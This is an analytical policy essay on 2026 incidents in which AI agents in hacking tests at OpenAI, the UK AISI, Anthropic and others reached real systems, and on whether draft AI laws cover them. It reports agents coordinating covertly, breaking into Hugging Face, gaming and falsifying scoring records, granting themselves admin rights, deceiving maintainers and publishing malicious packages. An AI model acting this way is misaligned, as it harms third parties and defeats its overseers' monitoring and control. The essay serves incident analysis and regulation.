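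The well-documented cases all began as hacking exercises. In these exercises, the agent usually has to retrieve a "flag", a piece of secret data that proves it got into the target computer. Developers want to know how much a model could help an attacker, so they switch off the filters, called classifiers, that normally block dangerous requests.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

OpenAI was using ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a specified flaw in a piece of software. The agents ran in sandboxes with no direct internet connection, but they could download software from Artifactory, a storage service on OpenAI's internal network, and Artifactory could reach the internet. About 95% of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release and had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which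 is publicly available.

The behaviour started two months before the attack, in training runs unrelated to ExploitGym. On 12 May an agent that needed a missing file left a note in Artifactory asking other agents to upload it. More agents found such notes and added their own, until they were using the service as a message board. The dates below come from OpenAI's August technical report.

| Date | Event | Days until OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack |
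|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent leaves the first message for other agents | 69 |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through Artifactory; at about this time an internal team sees both the message board and the forbidden internet access | 55 |
| 27 June | An alert leads staff to the message board; they let the test continue | 23 |
| 5 July | Staff discover that agents have taken administrator control of Artifactory | 15 |
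| 11 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | 9 |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack | 4 |
| 19 July | An alert reveals agents attacking OpenAI's own systems | 1 |
| 20 July | OpenAI makes the link | 0 |

OpenAI's staff saw signs of trouble three times before the attack. On 27 June, a tool alerted them that an agent was scanning the internal network. The staff on call correctly traced the scan to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using Artifactory to exchange messages, but advised that there was no need to stop the run. A week later, the agents' traffic knocked Artifactory offline. Responders then found an unauthorised administrator account, took the service down, removed the password shared by all the agents, and built a new copy of it.

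In July, responders handled the incident as a break-in to one piece of software. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) concedes that the leaders of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although a team had seen it in May and on-call staff in June. The rebuild erased the board only as a side effect. OpenAI's alarms had worked reasonably well, but the company had no rule that treated unauthorized communication between agents as a reason to stop.

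Hacking tests resumed on 7 July. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), conducted with Redwood Research, describes new runs, the earliest of which began at about 21:00 UTC that day. OpenAI's log shows agents back on the internet about three hours later.

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed in a public dataset, and posted them on a new message board. Early the next morning an agent got a Hugging Face server to reveal some of the company's own credentials, and by the afternoon agents were running commands on its machines. They eventually ran code on 41 production servers, gained administrator access to a cluster of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories and a limited amount of private data. The Decoder, a news site, reported that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated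 actions over two and a half days in its forensic analysis. The agents also used strangers' accounts on four other services.

Hugging Face cut the agents off on 13 July, about two days after they first got in. The attack had shrunk by then. METR found that a large share of the agents, including the most important coordinators, had stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 on 12 July, but it could not find out why.

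Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, blamed "an autonomous AI agent system" and reported no sign of tampering with the public models and datasets that its users download. The company had recognised an AI agent from the outside within days and had contacted the FBI, but it did not yet know that OpenAI was running the agent. OpenAI got in touch on 17 July, but as a customer worried about whether the breach had exposed its data.

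The alert that finally prompted OpenAI to act came at 12:03 on 19 July, when a monitoring tool flagged unusual requests connected with Artifactory's permissions. The alert was unrelated to Hugging Face. Staff began stopping the runs five and a half hours later, at 17:37. In that time, agents gained administrator control of an OpenAI research cluster and read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys.

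The next day, responders found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and called the company, which had already replaced two of the credentials. Hugging Face's investigators had meanwhile found the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server, so they might have traced the attack without help. OpenAI publicly admitted its role on 21 July.

The Decoder estimated that at least a week had passed between the first problematic behaviour and OpenAI's discovery of it. OpenAI later published dates from May and June that extend the gap to almost ten weeks. OpenAI is the only source for those earlier dates, because METR and Redwood had agreed to examine only the period from 26 June to 13 July and did not check the company's report.

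### Why OpenAI's agents did it

OpenAI identifies four patterns in the agents' conduct: cheating on tasks, persisting when a task seemed impossible, communicating through unapproved channels, and adopting one another's goals. The evidence about impossible tasks is especially clear. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 (22%) that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board.

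Training had also rewarded similar behaviour. In one exercise, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It gained access to where the original was stored, copied it, and received a high score, which reinforced the behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed one of the training runs behind the research model, it found that agents had probed their surroundings increasingly often during the run. The research model had also trained while the first message board was in use, which may explain how quickly its agents set up another.

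The company also blames gaps in its safeguards. It uses software to monitor many of its agents' chain of thought, the text a model writes while working on a problem, but it had not applied this monitoring to the ExploitGym runs. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. The estimate is probably generous, because OpenAI has since improved its monitoring with hindsight. An earlier alert also helps only if somebody acts on it, and nobody stopped the test on 27 June.

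After reading about 1,300 of the agents' records, METR and Redwood concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the test's scoring program worked, so that they could fool it. OpenAI (2026) had said in its first statement that the models broke in to get the test's solutions. By METR's account, the agents already had a way to produce the answers. According to Greenblatt, they developed a universal cheat in less than four hours. But they had read the paper on ExploitGym and concluded that the scoring program would also check *how* they had obtained each flag.

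OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make this check. The agents could have submitted their answers on the first day and received full marks, so they did not need to attack Hugging Face even to cheat.

METR's other findings make the agents' behaviour look less like a simple search for loopholes. More than 90% of the 533 agents active on the board before the attack began joined in, and about 700 agents took part in total. Agents recognised in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, and many recognised that it was unethical. The main reasons they gave for joining were that the information would help the group cheat and that they were inclined to help their peers. Some agents deliberately risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for the others. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little computing budget left and pressed them to volunteer.

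The agents partly succeeded in tampering with their own records. They built a tool that made the record show one command while the machine ran another, and METR found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of those it read. All the falsifications it caught were small, obvious tests. The agents seem to have been trying to fool the automated scorer rather than human investigators, but investigators who depend on the same records still have reason to worry.

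METR acknowledges several limits to its work. Three investigators spent six days at OpenAI, and the company could remove non-public information from their report. They had far too much material to read themselves, so they used GPT-5.6 Sol for much of the analysis, even though that model had taken part in the attack. METR noticed that the model tended to adopt the perspective of the agents it was reading about, and in one case it didn't say explicitly that an agent's conduct was malicious and deceptive. METR did not catch the model lying, but isn't confident that it would have caught a lie. METR also says that it didn't want to discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its editorial decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

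### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI was comparing two simulated company networks by having seven models attack them. It had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. Between 25 and 28 July, some of the agents used that access against real people. The most serious case was an attempt to slip malicious code into a public software project.

On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security team noticed data leaving a test machine through Tor, a network that hides where internet traffic comes from. The agent was using Tor to get around restrictions on GitHub, the site that hosts the software project. Staff began reading the agent's records within minutes and contained the incident in about an hour. This was much faster than OpenAI's response on 19 July, but AISI had gone three days without noticing anything. AISI acknowledges that its general network monitoring caught the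 traffic after the fact, and that it had no system for watching the test as it ran. An agent doing the same things over an ordinary connection might have continued for longer.

Members of the public had probably noticed first. A GitHub user flagged the code as malicious while the agent was still running. The agent denied wrongdoing, then replaced the harmful part with a new version and claimed to have fixed a mistake, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Another person opened the suspicious code in an isolated environment, and the project's maintainer refused to accept it. Because the agent was using false identities, none of these people had an obvious way to know that they should contact a British government institute.

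AISI says it has found no real-world harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance. It counted 19 unsanctioned actions in its 122 runs. Claude Mythos 5, an Anthropic model, took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs (21%). GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, both in one of its 35 runs (3%). The other five models took none in 44 runs combined.

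None of these figures measures how often agents misbehave in ordinary use. AISI had switched off the classifiers and opened internet access, a combination that ordinary customers don't get. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe, wrongly, that the challenge had no solution within its limits. An agent that believes this has to either give up or go outside its limits, and AISI suspects that near-impossible tasks encourage agents to go outside them.

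The runs also weren't independent. Later agents reused what an earlier agent had left behind, so one agent's misconduct could make several other runs look worse. Most of the 19 actions came from one sustained effort by one agent. The same problem weakens the comparison between Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, though the gap is large enough to justify a proper experiment. The counts still show that two companies' models can behave this way without anyone asking them to deceive people.

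### Anthropic's four cases, and those of Meta and Google

On 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic stopped all its hacking tests and began searching the records of 141,006 test runs in which its Claude models could have reached the internet. By the next day it had identified three incidents, the earliest of which dated from April. It made them public in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026).

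In August, staff assembling records for METR discovered a fourth incident, from January, in a set of tests that the first search had missed. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious. It published its analysis in September as *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*.

An outside company, Irregular, had built all four tests. The instructions told Claude that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. The instructions also didn't specify which systems Claude was allowed to attack.

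The case with the most direct harm involved Claude Opus 4.7. Its fictional target had the same name as a real company, and in four runs, when the model had trouble reaching the fictional target, it attacked the real company. The model obtained passwords and several hundred rows of data from a live database, and Anthropic later added that the model had deleted records. In all four runs, it eventually identified the company as real but continued the attack.

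Mythos 5 went further to reach its target. It learned that a user at the fictional company would install a software package that didn't exist yet, so it decided to publish a malicious one under that name on PyPI, the public library from which programmers install most Python software. It needed an email address to open an account. To get one, it first tried to obtain a phone number and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. It eventually found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. Fifteen outside systems installed the package, all apparently belonging to security firms that scan new software. One scanner leaked its credentials, and Mythos 5 used them to get into that firm's database. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour.

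An internal research model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real. In the January case, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after it was unable to abort its task. Anthropic has studied that case in less depth.

The victims played little part in discovering these incidents. Before publishing its July account, Anthropic reached two of the three organisations affected by the first three incidents, and neither had detected the intrusion. PyPI had caught and removed the malicious package, but this did not lead anyone to Anthropic. Hugging Face, whose business is hosting software and which faced hundreds of agents at once, was much better prepared than most companies would be.

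Meta and Google have confirmed that their models also entered real companies' systems during tests. Meta's case, which CNN reported in August, was another in which a model was accidentally connected to the internet. The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had broken into three companies' systems.

### Rogue models or badly designed tests?

In July, Anthropic argued that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than a model failure. It had told Claude that there was no internet, so Claude assumed the real systems it found were simulated. Ross McKerchar of the security company Sophos made a similar argument about both developers in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*. He described the OpenAI breach as "more of a containment story than an attacker story" and saw the same lessons in Anthropic's disclosure. In his view, ordinary computer security rules would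 have prevented the incidents at both companies.

Better isolation would have kept all of Anthropic's agents away from real companies, and AISI's agents relied on a connection that AISI had chosen to give them. Clearer instructions also help. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Mythos 5 run and inserted a reminder to leave other systems alone, the model stopped immediately 90% of the time. OpenAI found that agents on ExploitGym were more than 100 times less likely to compromise OpenAI's infrastructure when they had the instructions and software setup of ordinary ChatGPT.

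By September, Anthropic had withdrawn its July explanation. The company now thinks it was wrong to make strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude wrote. It attributes the incidents to two kinds of misalignment: "biased reasoning", which means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and "recklessness", which means being willing to risk harm to finish a task.

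Several experiments on Mythos 5 support the change of mind. Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model what it had seen during the incident, one piece at a time, and the copies judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly drawn that conclusion in about 1% of its steps. Anthropic also edited the record to strengthen the evidence that the system was real. Just before the decision to publish the package, these edits raised the share of replays in which the model acknowledged that the target might be real from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about as often as before. It dropped its plan only when a message stated outright that it was on the public internet, and in 22% of those replays it then looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

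These replays start partway through a run, so the model may be continuing what it had already begun. The effect of the reminder suggests this, because the share of replays in which the model stopped fell from 90% to 40% if it took three more steps after reading the reminder.

In July, Anthropic's best evidence that newer models behave better was the research model that stopped its attack by itself. When the company replayed that run, the model continued the attack most of the time, so the good outcome may have been luck. But in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 test, two later models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1, took severely harmful action about 30% of the time, compared with about 80% for Mythos 5. All three models took the same test, so bad test design can't explain the difference.

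Anthropic was judging its own models, but its revised conclusion is easier to believe because it goes against the company's interest. Anthropic has also signed an agreement giving METR wide access for an independent investigation.

Other critics suspect that the companies were showing off. Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* quoted the security expert Marcus Hutchins, who called OpenAI's first statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second". He may well be right about its tone, but a staged attack would be hard to reconcile with the order of events, because Hugging Face had caught the intruders, contacted the FBI and published its own account before OpenAI realised that it was involved. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, by contrast, complained that few people seemed ready to acknowledge what the attack implied. Its author discloses that his fiancé works at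 Anthropic.

The case for blaming the test is strongest for Opus 4.7. The model attacked a company that had the right name and was reachable from the exercise, and it became much less likely to go ahead when Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack. The case is weaker for AISI's agent, which had not been told that the internet was fake. The agent wrote that GitHub was probably "genuinely real", yet appears to have decided that the developers it was deceiving were part of the exercise.

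The explanation that the software took its instructions too literally is weakest for OpenAI's agents. One of them wrote that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead when another agent posted "GO" on the message board. A few others read the same board, called the attack unethical and refused to join, so the test did not force the agents to take part. The explanation fits even less well for the agents that gave up their own chance of passing to help the group, because OpenAI had asked each agent only to solve its own task.

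## Do the legal definitions fit the incidents?

Of the definitions in H.R. 9917, California's SB 53 and the EU's Code of Practice, only the Code's definition of loss-of-control risk clearly fits the OpenAI and AISI incidents. It requires developers to assess a risk but doesn't require them to report an event. Every other clause either doesn't apply or depends on wording that lawyers could dispute.

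The results below are one interpretation of the texts, and no court or agency has endorsed them.

| Text | Clause | OpenAI's agents | AISI's agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| H.R. 9917 | Interference with a shutdown instruction | Not covered | Not covered |
| H.R. 9917 | Unintended conduct causing 10 deaths or $100 million of damage | Not covered | Not covered |
| H.R. 9917 | Concealment from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism | Arguable | Not covered |
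| H.R. 9917 | Loss-of-control scenario | Arguable | Arguable |
| H.R. 9917 | Exemption for structured testing | Arguable | Probably exempt |
| SB 53 | Access to weights that leads to injury | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Catastrophic risk that causes harm | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Loss of control that causes injury | Not covered | Not covered |
| SB 53 | Deception of the developer | Arguable | Not covered |
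| EU Code | Loss-of-control risk (assessment only) | Covered | Covered |
| EU Code | Serious cybersecurity breach | Arguable | Not covered |
| EU AI Act | Serious incident | Arguable | Not covered |

Many of the legal criteria clearly do not fit the incidents. Nobody died or was injured, and nothing the companies have published points to losses near $100 million. Neither group of agents resisted a shutdown. OpenAI's agents did rebuild their message board after staff took Artifactory offline on 5 July, but Artifactory is a storage service, not an AI system.

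### Unintended goals and forbidden means

H.R. 9917 defines a loss-of-control scenario by the goal a system pursues, and people had given both groups of agents their goals. AISI says its agent acted to complete its assigned task. OpenAI calls its agents' actions a by-product of trying to solve the test in its technical report, but in a post published on 26 August it said the actions were "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". OpenAI was not interpreting a bill in either document, but in a dispute over the definition, its lawyers would quote the report and the government's lawyers would quote the post.

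The bill doesn't specify whether its clause on unintended goals covers intermediate goals or only final ones. AISI's agent was trying to solve a hacking challenge, which AISI intended, but as a step towards that it tried to get a volunteer to accept malicious code, which AISI did not intend. If intermediate goals count, the clause covers almost all misbehaviour, because any forbidden method can be described as an unintended goal, but if only final goals count, it misses most of the known cases.

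A regulator would have a better case against the OpenAI agents that risked failing their own tasks to run experiments for others. OpenAI had asked each agent to solve its own task, and helping another agent cheat is not obviously a step towards that. According to the technical report, messages between agents caused some of them "to deviate from their goal". But this argument applies less easily to the agents that broke into Hugging Face to improve their own scores, even though the break-in did the damage.

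### Was it still a test?

The exemption for tests in the US House of Representatives bill is broader than the phrase "controlled environment" suggests. Even if OpenAI's test stopped being red-teaming when the agents got out, it could still be exempt as "other structured testing", because those words fit a structured test in a badly controlled environment quite well.

The regulator would have a stronger argument if it relied on the word "occurrence". The bill counts only occurrences outside testing, and the regulator could argue that an agent running commands on Hugging Face's servers meets that condition because Hugging Face had not agreed to take part in any test. OpenAI could respond that the agent was still being scored at the time, so the occurrence was part of testing. Both arguments are reasonable, and it is unclear which would succeed.

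AISI's position is, surprisingly, stronger. It had given its agents open access to the internet, so they never left the environment it had set up. That environment was not very controlled, which makes the exercise "other structured testing" rather than "red-teaming", but the exemption covers both.

Training is a different matter because it is not testing in the ordinary sense. OpenAI traces the agents' conduct to training runs in May. On 8 May, an agent was given a spreadsheet task that referred to files it could not reach, and it tried to access the internet by exploiting a flaw in Artifactory. In another training exercise, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time stamp, but the interface had no control for this. The agent gave itself full administrative rights and used them to change the time.

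H.R. 9917 lists altering safety restrictions without authorisation as an example of loss of control, which describes the time-stamp case rather well. The exemption probably doesn't apply to that case. The bill might therefore cover the faked time stamp but not the break-in at Hugging Face.

### The model that nobody could buy

Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI never offered to anyone. The bill would exclude that model if each system is considered separately, which is the natural reading.

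The bill could also be read to cover OpenAI's unreleased research model. A company becomes a "covered entity" by selling access to one large, high-earning system. It must then be able to stop "a covered technology of such covered entity", and the definition of covered technology depends only on what the computing power cost. OpenAI says the research model is comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, which it sells. Sol could therefore make OpenAI a covered entity, and the research model would be one of its covered technologies. A court might reject this reading because the bill defines a covered entity by reference to "such technology" throughout. Congress could settle the point by adding "whether or not released".

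Even Sol may fall outside the bill for a while under the revenue test, if it first went on sale in 2026.

AISI could not be a covered entity, because it sells nothing and the bill excludes anyone who operates a system only for non-commercial use. The duty to report what AISI's agents did would fall on Anthropic and OpenAI, which made the models but weren't running them. A covered company has 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, so a developer in this position could wait for its tester to tell it what had happened.

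### Who has to be deceived

AISI's agent hid its tracks from a volunteer maintainer. H.R. 9917 covers concealment from "a monitoring or shutdown mechanism", which doesn't describe a volunteer reading code. The agent also used Tor to get around GitHub's restrictions. The bill doesn't specify whose mechanism it means, so an official might try to count those restrictions, but blocking access is not the same as monitoring. SB 53 doesn't cover the agent's deception of strangers because it applies only to deception of the developer.

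OpenAI's agents come closer to meeting both definitions. They tried to erase or falsify their own records so that an automated scoring program would not detect their cheating. A scoring program could count as a monitor, because it checks what an agent did, or as a tool that only marks the result.

The agents also may not have concealed anything. OpenAI reports that none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its scorers and monitors ultimately saw. This may be compatible with the falsified transcripts METR found, since those came only from small tests. But if OpenAI is right, the agents attempted concealment and failed, and H.R. 9917, unlike the Hawley-Blumenthal bill, doesn't mention attempts.

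Under SB 53, the most promising evidence is more technical. On 26 June an agent gained administrator rights over Artifactory by submitting a forged access token, which the software wrongly accepted. In July agents stored an altered software package there under the name of a trusted one. Submitting a forged token is deceptive even when software, rather than a person, accepts it, and the controls involved were the developer's own.

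SB 53 exempts evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behaviour, and ExploitGym is designed to elicit hacking. The more an official treats forged tokens as deception, the more easily OpenAI can argue that its test was designed to elicit that deception. The official could reply that the test covered an assigned target, not OpenAI's storage service.

The official would still have to prove that catastrophic risk had materially increased. OpenAI helped that case by calling the breach the first known case of a group of AI agents attacking without authorisation, but the official would still have to infer a good deal to show a risk of 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage.

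### Harm and near misses in Europe

Both incidents meet the definition of loss of control in the EU's Code because nobody was reliably directing the agents, even though both developers could still shut their models down. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) says the definition arguably covers even a model that only cheats on a test, because its user cannot reliably get it to do the task. On that reading, both incidents easily meet it.

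The AI Act's definition of a serious incident is a much worse fit. Hugging Face is important to programmers, but it isn't obviously critical infrastructure, and the disruption was not irreversible. The agents did take private data, which might have breached data protection rights, depending on whose data it was. AISI found no resulting harm.

The Code's duty to report serious cybersecurity breaches is more useful, because agents took administrator control of one of OpenAI's own research clusters. Again, though, the rules generally exclude research and testing before a model reaches the market. AISI's agents did not attack its internal systems, so the duty would not apply there.

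### Whose intention counts

AISI's agents ran on other companies' models, so the developer and the operator were different organisations. H.R. 9917 refers to a goal not intended "by the developer or operator". Like the bill's clause on unintended conduct, this wording leaves it unclear whether misuse counts. If a goal qualifies when only one of the two did not intend it, any use that the developer's terms forbid could count as a loss of control.

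Outside testing companies complicate this further. OpenAI has disclosed that Irregular, which also built Anthropic's hacking tests, ran OpenAI's models in an exercise that was supposed to be isolated from the internet, but a setup mistake left a connection open. Because Irregular ran the exercise, its instructions would probably determine what the agents were allowed to do. If those instructions didn't cover this, an official might have to rely on OpenAI's general rules for its models.

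Intentions can differ even within one company. OpenAI's on-call staff let the test continue on 27 June although they had found the message board, which the leaders of the security response did not know about. A lawyer could argue that OpenAI tolerated the message board from then on, so using it was no longer unauthorised. A statute could prevent this argument by requiring a named person's written approval before any change to an agent's limits. It could also provide that an operator's permission counts only within the developer's limits, so that a criminal who rents a model could not authorise an attack with it.

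### Intention and concealment in software

An official can't rely on an agent's answers about its motives, but its written reasoning may help. OpenAI found that its agents' reasoning was "highly explicit" about their attempts to deceive the scorer. Reasoning that excuses an agent deserves less trust. Anthropic at first relied on what Claude had written about its targets being simulated, but withdrew that explanation two months later.

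Actions alone are often ambiguous. After OpenAI restricted what agents could do in Artifactory, the agents began putting messages in folder names, where someone who opened only the stored files would not have seen them. The agents may have been hiding the messages, or they may have used folder names because those still worked.

A narrower definition could avoid the question of motive by treating an agent as concealing something if it falsifies or deletes a record of its actions, or disables a tool that would have recorded them. Investigators could check this by comparing the agent's record with a copy of the logs that the agent could not access. The definition would include some innocent conduct, such as deleting old logs to free up disk space, but officials could quickly dismiss such cases. Hiding a capability by deliberately doing badly on a test would need a separate rule, because it doesn't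 alter any record.

### A model, a running copy or an event

When politicians call for the power to shut down a rogue model, it matters what they mean by "model". Thousands of copies of the same weights may be running at once, with different tools and instructions. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to join the attack, while others running on the same model took part.

In practice, both organisations shut down far more than the copies that had misbehaved. AISI ended all related tests and disabled internal access to its most capable models. OpenAI reported that it had shut down all work on the research model's family by 23 July. It then stopped training and running the research model and others derived from it, and on 29 July it shut down another version it had since found. This was sensible, because the company didn't yet know why the agents had behaved as they did.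 It was also fairly cheap, because the research model had no customers.

Under H.R. 9917, the Secretary could respond to an incident by ordering a company to suspend a single account or shut down the whole system, as long as the action was proportionate. Neither order would have suited the GPT-5.6 Sol incident. Suspending a customer's account would have done nothing, because the agents were OpenAI's own. A full shutdown would have cut off public access because of what some copies did in a test without the usual safeguards. *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes lawmakers for leaving it unclear what a kill switch would shut off.

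An order that names a model can also miss what its agents leave behind. On 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found signing keys and code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory, and used them to regain administrator access. Shutting down the original research model would not have removed the keys. An order would have to cover such material too, and H.R. 9917 does not list that power among its examples.

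### Degrees of lost control

A definition with only two outcomes, control or no control, puts a wiped database in the same category as human extinction. Stix and colleagues at Apollo Research propose three degrees instead. *Deviation* covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience but are fairly easy to contain. *Bounded loss of control* covers great damage that people can contain, though perhaps only with great effort or expense. *Strict loss of control* covers permanent harm of the greatest severity, such as human extinction.

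They arrived at these by reviewing 130 works, in which they found 40 loss-of-control scenarios. Only 12 had enough detail for them to estimate the economic cost. They rated each scenario for severity, meaning how many people it affects and how badly, and for persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop the system and the harm it has set off. Cost stands in for both. The score is

100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) ÷ log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴),

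so a cost of $1 scores 0 and a cost of $550 trillion scores 100. The boundary between Deviation and Bounded loss of control is about $1.4 billion, an American threshold for national-level events adjusted for inflation, which scores 62. On the same scale, the $100 million in H.R. 9917 scores 54 and the $1 billion in SB 53 scores 61. An event could exceed either figure and still be a mere Deviation.

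The cheapest of the 12 scenarios would cost $30 billion, so none of them falls in the lowest degree. Both the OpenAI and the AISI incidents would fall there, as would an agent cancelling the wrong phone plan. The scale is reasonable for deciding when a national emergency has begun, but too coarse for deciding which incidents a company should report.

The scale also uses the same cost estimate for severity and persistence, so the two ratings are always equal. Stix and colleagues admit that the two are not equivalent in every case, and OpenAI's agents are an example. The damage was modest, but the behaviour survived the rebuilding of Artifactory and continued for weeks. A scale based on cost will rank such an incident near the bottom, although a regulator should want to know about incidents that are difficult to stop even when they do little damage.

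Safety engineers describe partial loss of control differently. Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, adapt a method from safety-critical industries. It treats a system as a controller that keeps a process within set limits, called safety constraints, and control is lost when the process goes outside them. Analysts start with the losses they want to prevent, work out which states of the system could lead to those losses, and then examine each part of the control loop, including the sensors, the controller's internal model of the process and any delays.

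Applying this to OpenAI separates failures that the phrase "loss of control" groups together. The sensor worked on 27 June, when an alert led staff to the message board. But the staff, who were the controller, did not understand what the board meant, so they took no action. AISI's agents lacked a constraint, which AISI would probably have written down if it had listed harm to strangers as a loss to prevent.

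The method suits an investigation better than a statute. An official could use it to establish which limit failed, when and for how long, but a law would still have to specify which limits matter. Barrett and colleagues also say they have not fully dealt with systems of many agents, and OpenAI's case involved about 700 agents.

### Four ways to write the definition

Legislators have based their definitions on harm, conduct or capability. They could also base one on whether a model exceeded its authorisation, which is close to what AISI means by "unsanctioned". Each of these four approaches would misclassify different incidents.

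| Basis | What it includes needlessly | What it misses | OpenAI's case | AISI's case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harm | Ordinary malfunctions that hurt someone | Near misses | Only if the threshold is low | No |
| Conduct | Trivial disobedience, if the list is broad | Conduct that nobody thought to list | Yes, under S. 2938 | Yes, under S. 2938 |
| Capability | Able models that have done nothing wrong | Misconduct by weaker models | Identifies the model, not the event | Identifies the model, not the event |
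| Exceeded authorisation | Minor oversteps | Harm that the operator permitted | Yes | Only if unstated limits count |

Harm is the easiest to prove, and the threshold can be low. The OECD's *OpenAI AI Models Escape Containment and Hack Hugging Face* (2026), an entry in a public monitor of AI events, classifies the case as an incident because a malfunction led directly to an attack that compromised Hugging Face's infrastructure. The entry doesn't represent the OECD's official view. But even the lowest threshold would exclude AISI's most serious case, because a volunteer prevented the harm by refusing some code. A harm-based rule would apply only once a less careful volunteer let such harm happen.

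A definition based on capability lets a regulator act early, but it doesn't distinguish a model in a locked-down product from the same model in a hacking test with its safeguards off. OpenAI's test differed from ordinary ChatGPT mostly in its setup. A capability threshold therefore works well for deciding which developers have duties, but poorly for deciding whether something has gone wrong.

A list of forbidden conduct covers only what its drafters foresaw. Few people writing a bill in 2025 would have listed agents recruiting one another through folder names. S. 2938 avoids this problem by covering anything beyond the scope that people intended, but that includes a chatbot answering in the wrong language.

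Exceeded authorisation comes closest to describing what went wrong in 2026. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's *affordances*, the resources and opportunities its environment gives it, from its *permissions*, what it is authorised to do with them. AISI gave its agents access to the open internet, an affordance, but said almost nothing about permissions. A rule based on stated permissions would therefore encourage operators to leave them vague, because an operator that forbade nothing would never have an incident to report. Legislators could fix this by basing the rule on what a reasonable operator would have allowed, similar to the test courts already use for negligence. That rule would cover an agent inventing people to pressure a volunteer, because no reasonable tester would have allowed it.

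This standard would still include far too much unless the law added a test of seriousness. The law could require a report only when an unauthorised action affects a person or computer system outside the operator's control, or defeats a safeguard. Both incidents would qualify. The time-stamp case would too, because the agent gave itself rights that nobody had granted. The wrong-language chatbot would not qualify. An agent that cancelled strangers' gym bookings would, which seems right in principle, but including such cases could produce a great many reports, so the duty might have to apply only to frontier developers at first.

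Such a rule would not need a general exemption for tests, because most tests affect nobody outside them. A hacking test in which the agent defeats only the safeguards it was told to attack would be authorised anyway. An order to shut down a public product should require stronger grounds than a report, such as serious harm or good evidence that it is about to happen.

### Is regulation possible at all?

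Some people would regard drafting legal definitions as futile. Heidelberg (2026), in *Nobody's Decision*, a post based on his book about AI and bureaucracy, argues that "to regulate or control AI, we will need AI". In his account, modern societies developed AI because they had become too complicated for people to run. Governments wanted better systems of transparency, accountability and regulation, and AI was partly an attempt to perfect them. Using more AI to control AI, he says, deepens the dependence that caused the problem, which he calls "iatrogenic", a medical term for an illness caused by treatment. He also asks who will control the AI that controls other AI.

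The claim about dependence is largely right. OpenAI monitors its agents with other models, and METR needed GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records of an attack that Sol had taken part in. OpenAI reported in July that Hugging Face's staff used open-source models to reconstruct what had happened to the company. No team of officials could read hundreds of millions of test records unaided.

Regulating AI is still possible. Financial regulators use computers to examine banks that run on computers, which works if the tools are independent of the bank and a person can check the results. Several of the decisive steps in 2026 needed no AI. A maintainer refused a piece of code, and an ordinary network alert exposed AISI's agent. Laws also bind companies, which have offices, bank accounts and executives whom a court can summon. California and the EU already have binding rules for frontier developers, although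 Heidelberg writes that governments have achieved little beyond soft agreements and unenforceable declarations.

His question about the controller bears on how legislators should define the behaviour. If a law depends on what an agent intended, officials will often need one model to interpret another's reasoning, and they may not notice when the interpretation is too generous, as Sol's tended to be in METR's investigation. Under a law that depends on whether an agent used a forged token or entered a third party's server, a model can find the relevant line in the log and a person can read it.

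## What controlled tests can show before release

A regulator has to rely on controlled tests to judge a model before it has harmed anyone. Testers try to find out whether the model could act against its operators, for instance by copying itself to another computer (*capability*), and whether it tends to do such things when nobody has asked it to (*propensity*).

A regulator needs to know both what a model can do and what it tends to do, because either answer alone can mislead. A model that could attack its operators but never tries is still dangerous if someone steals it or further training changes how it behaves. A model that keeps trying and failing does little damage, but its developer may use the same training methods to build a more capable one. The remedies also differ, since tight security and restricted access make sense for a very capable model, while a bad tendency is a reason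 to retrain a model or not release it.

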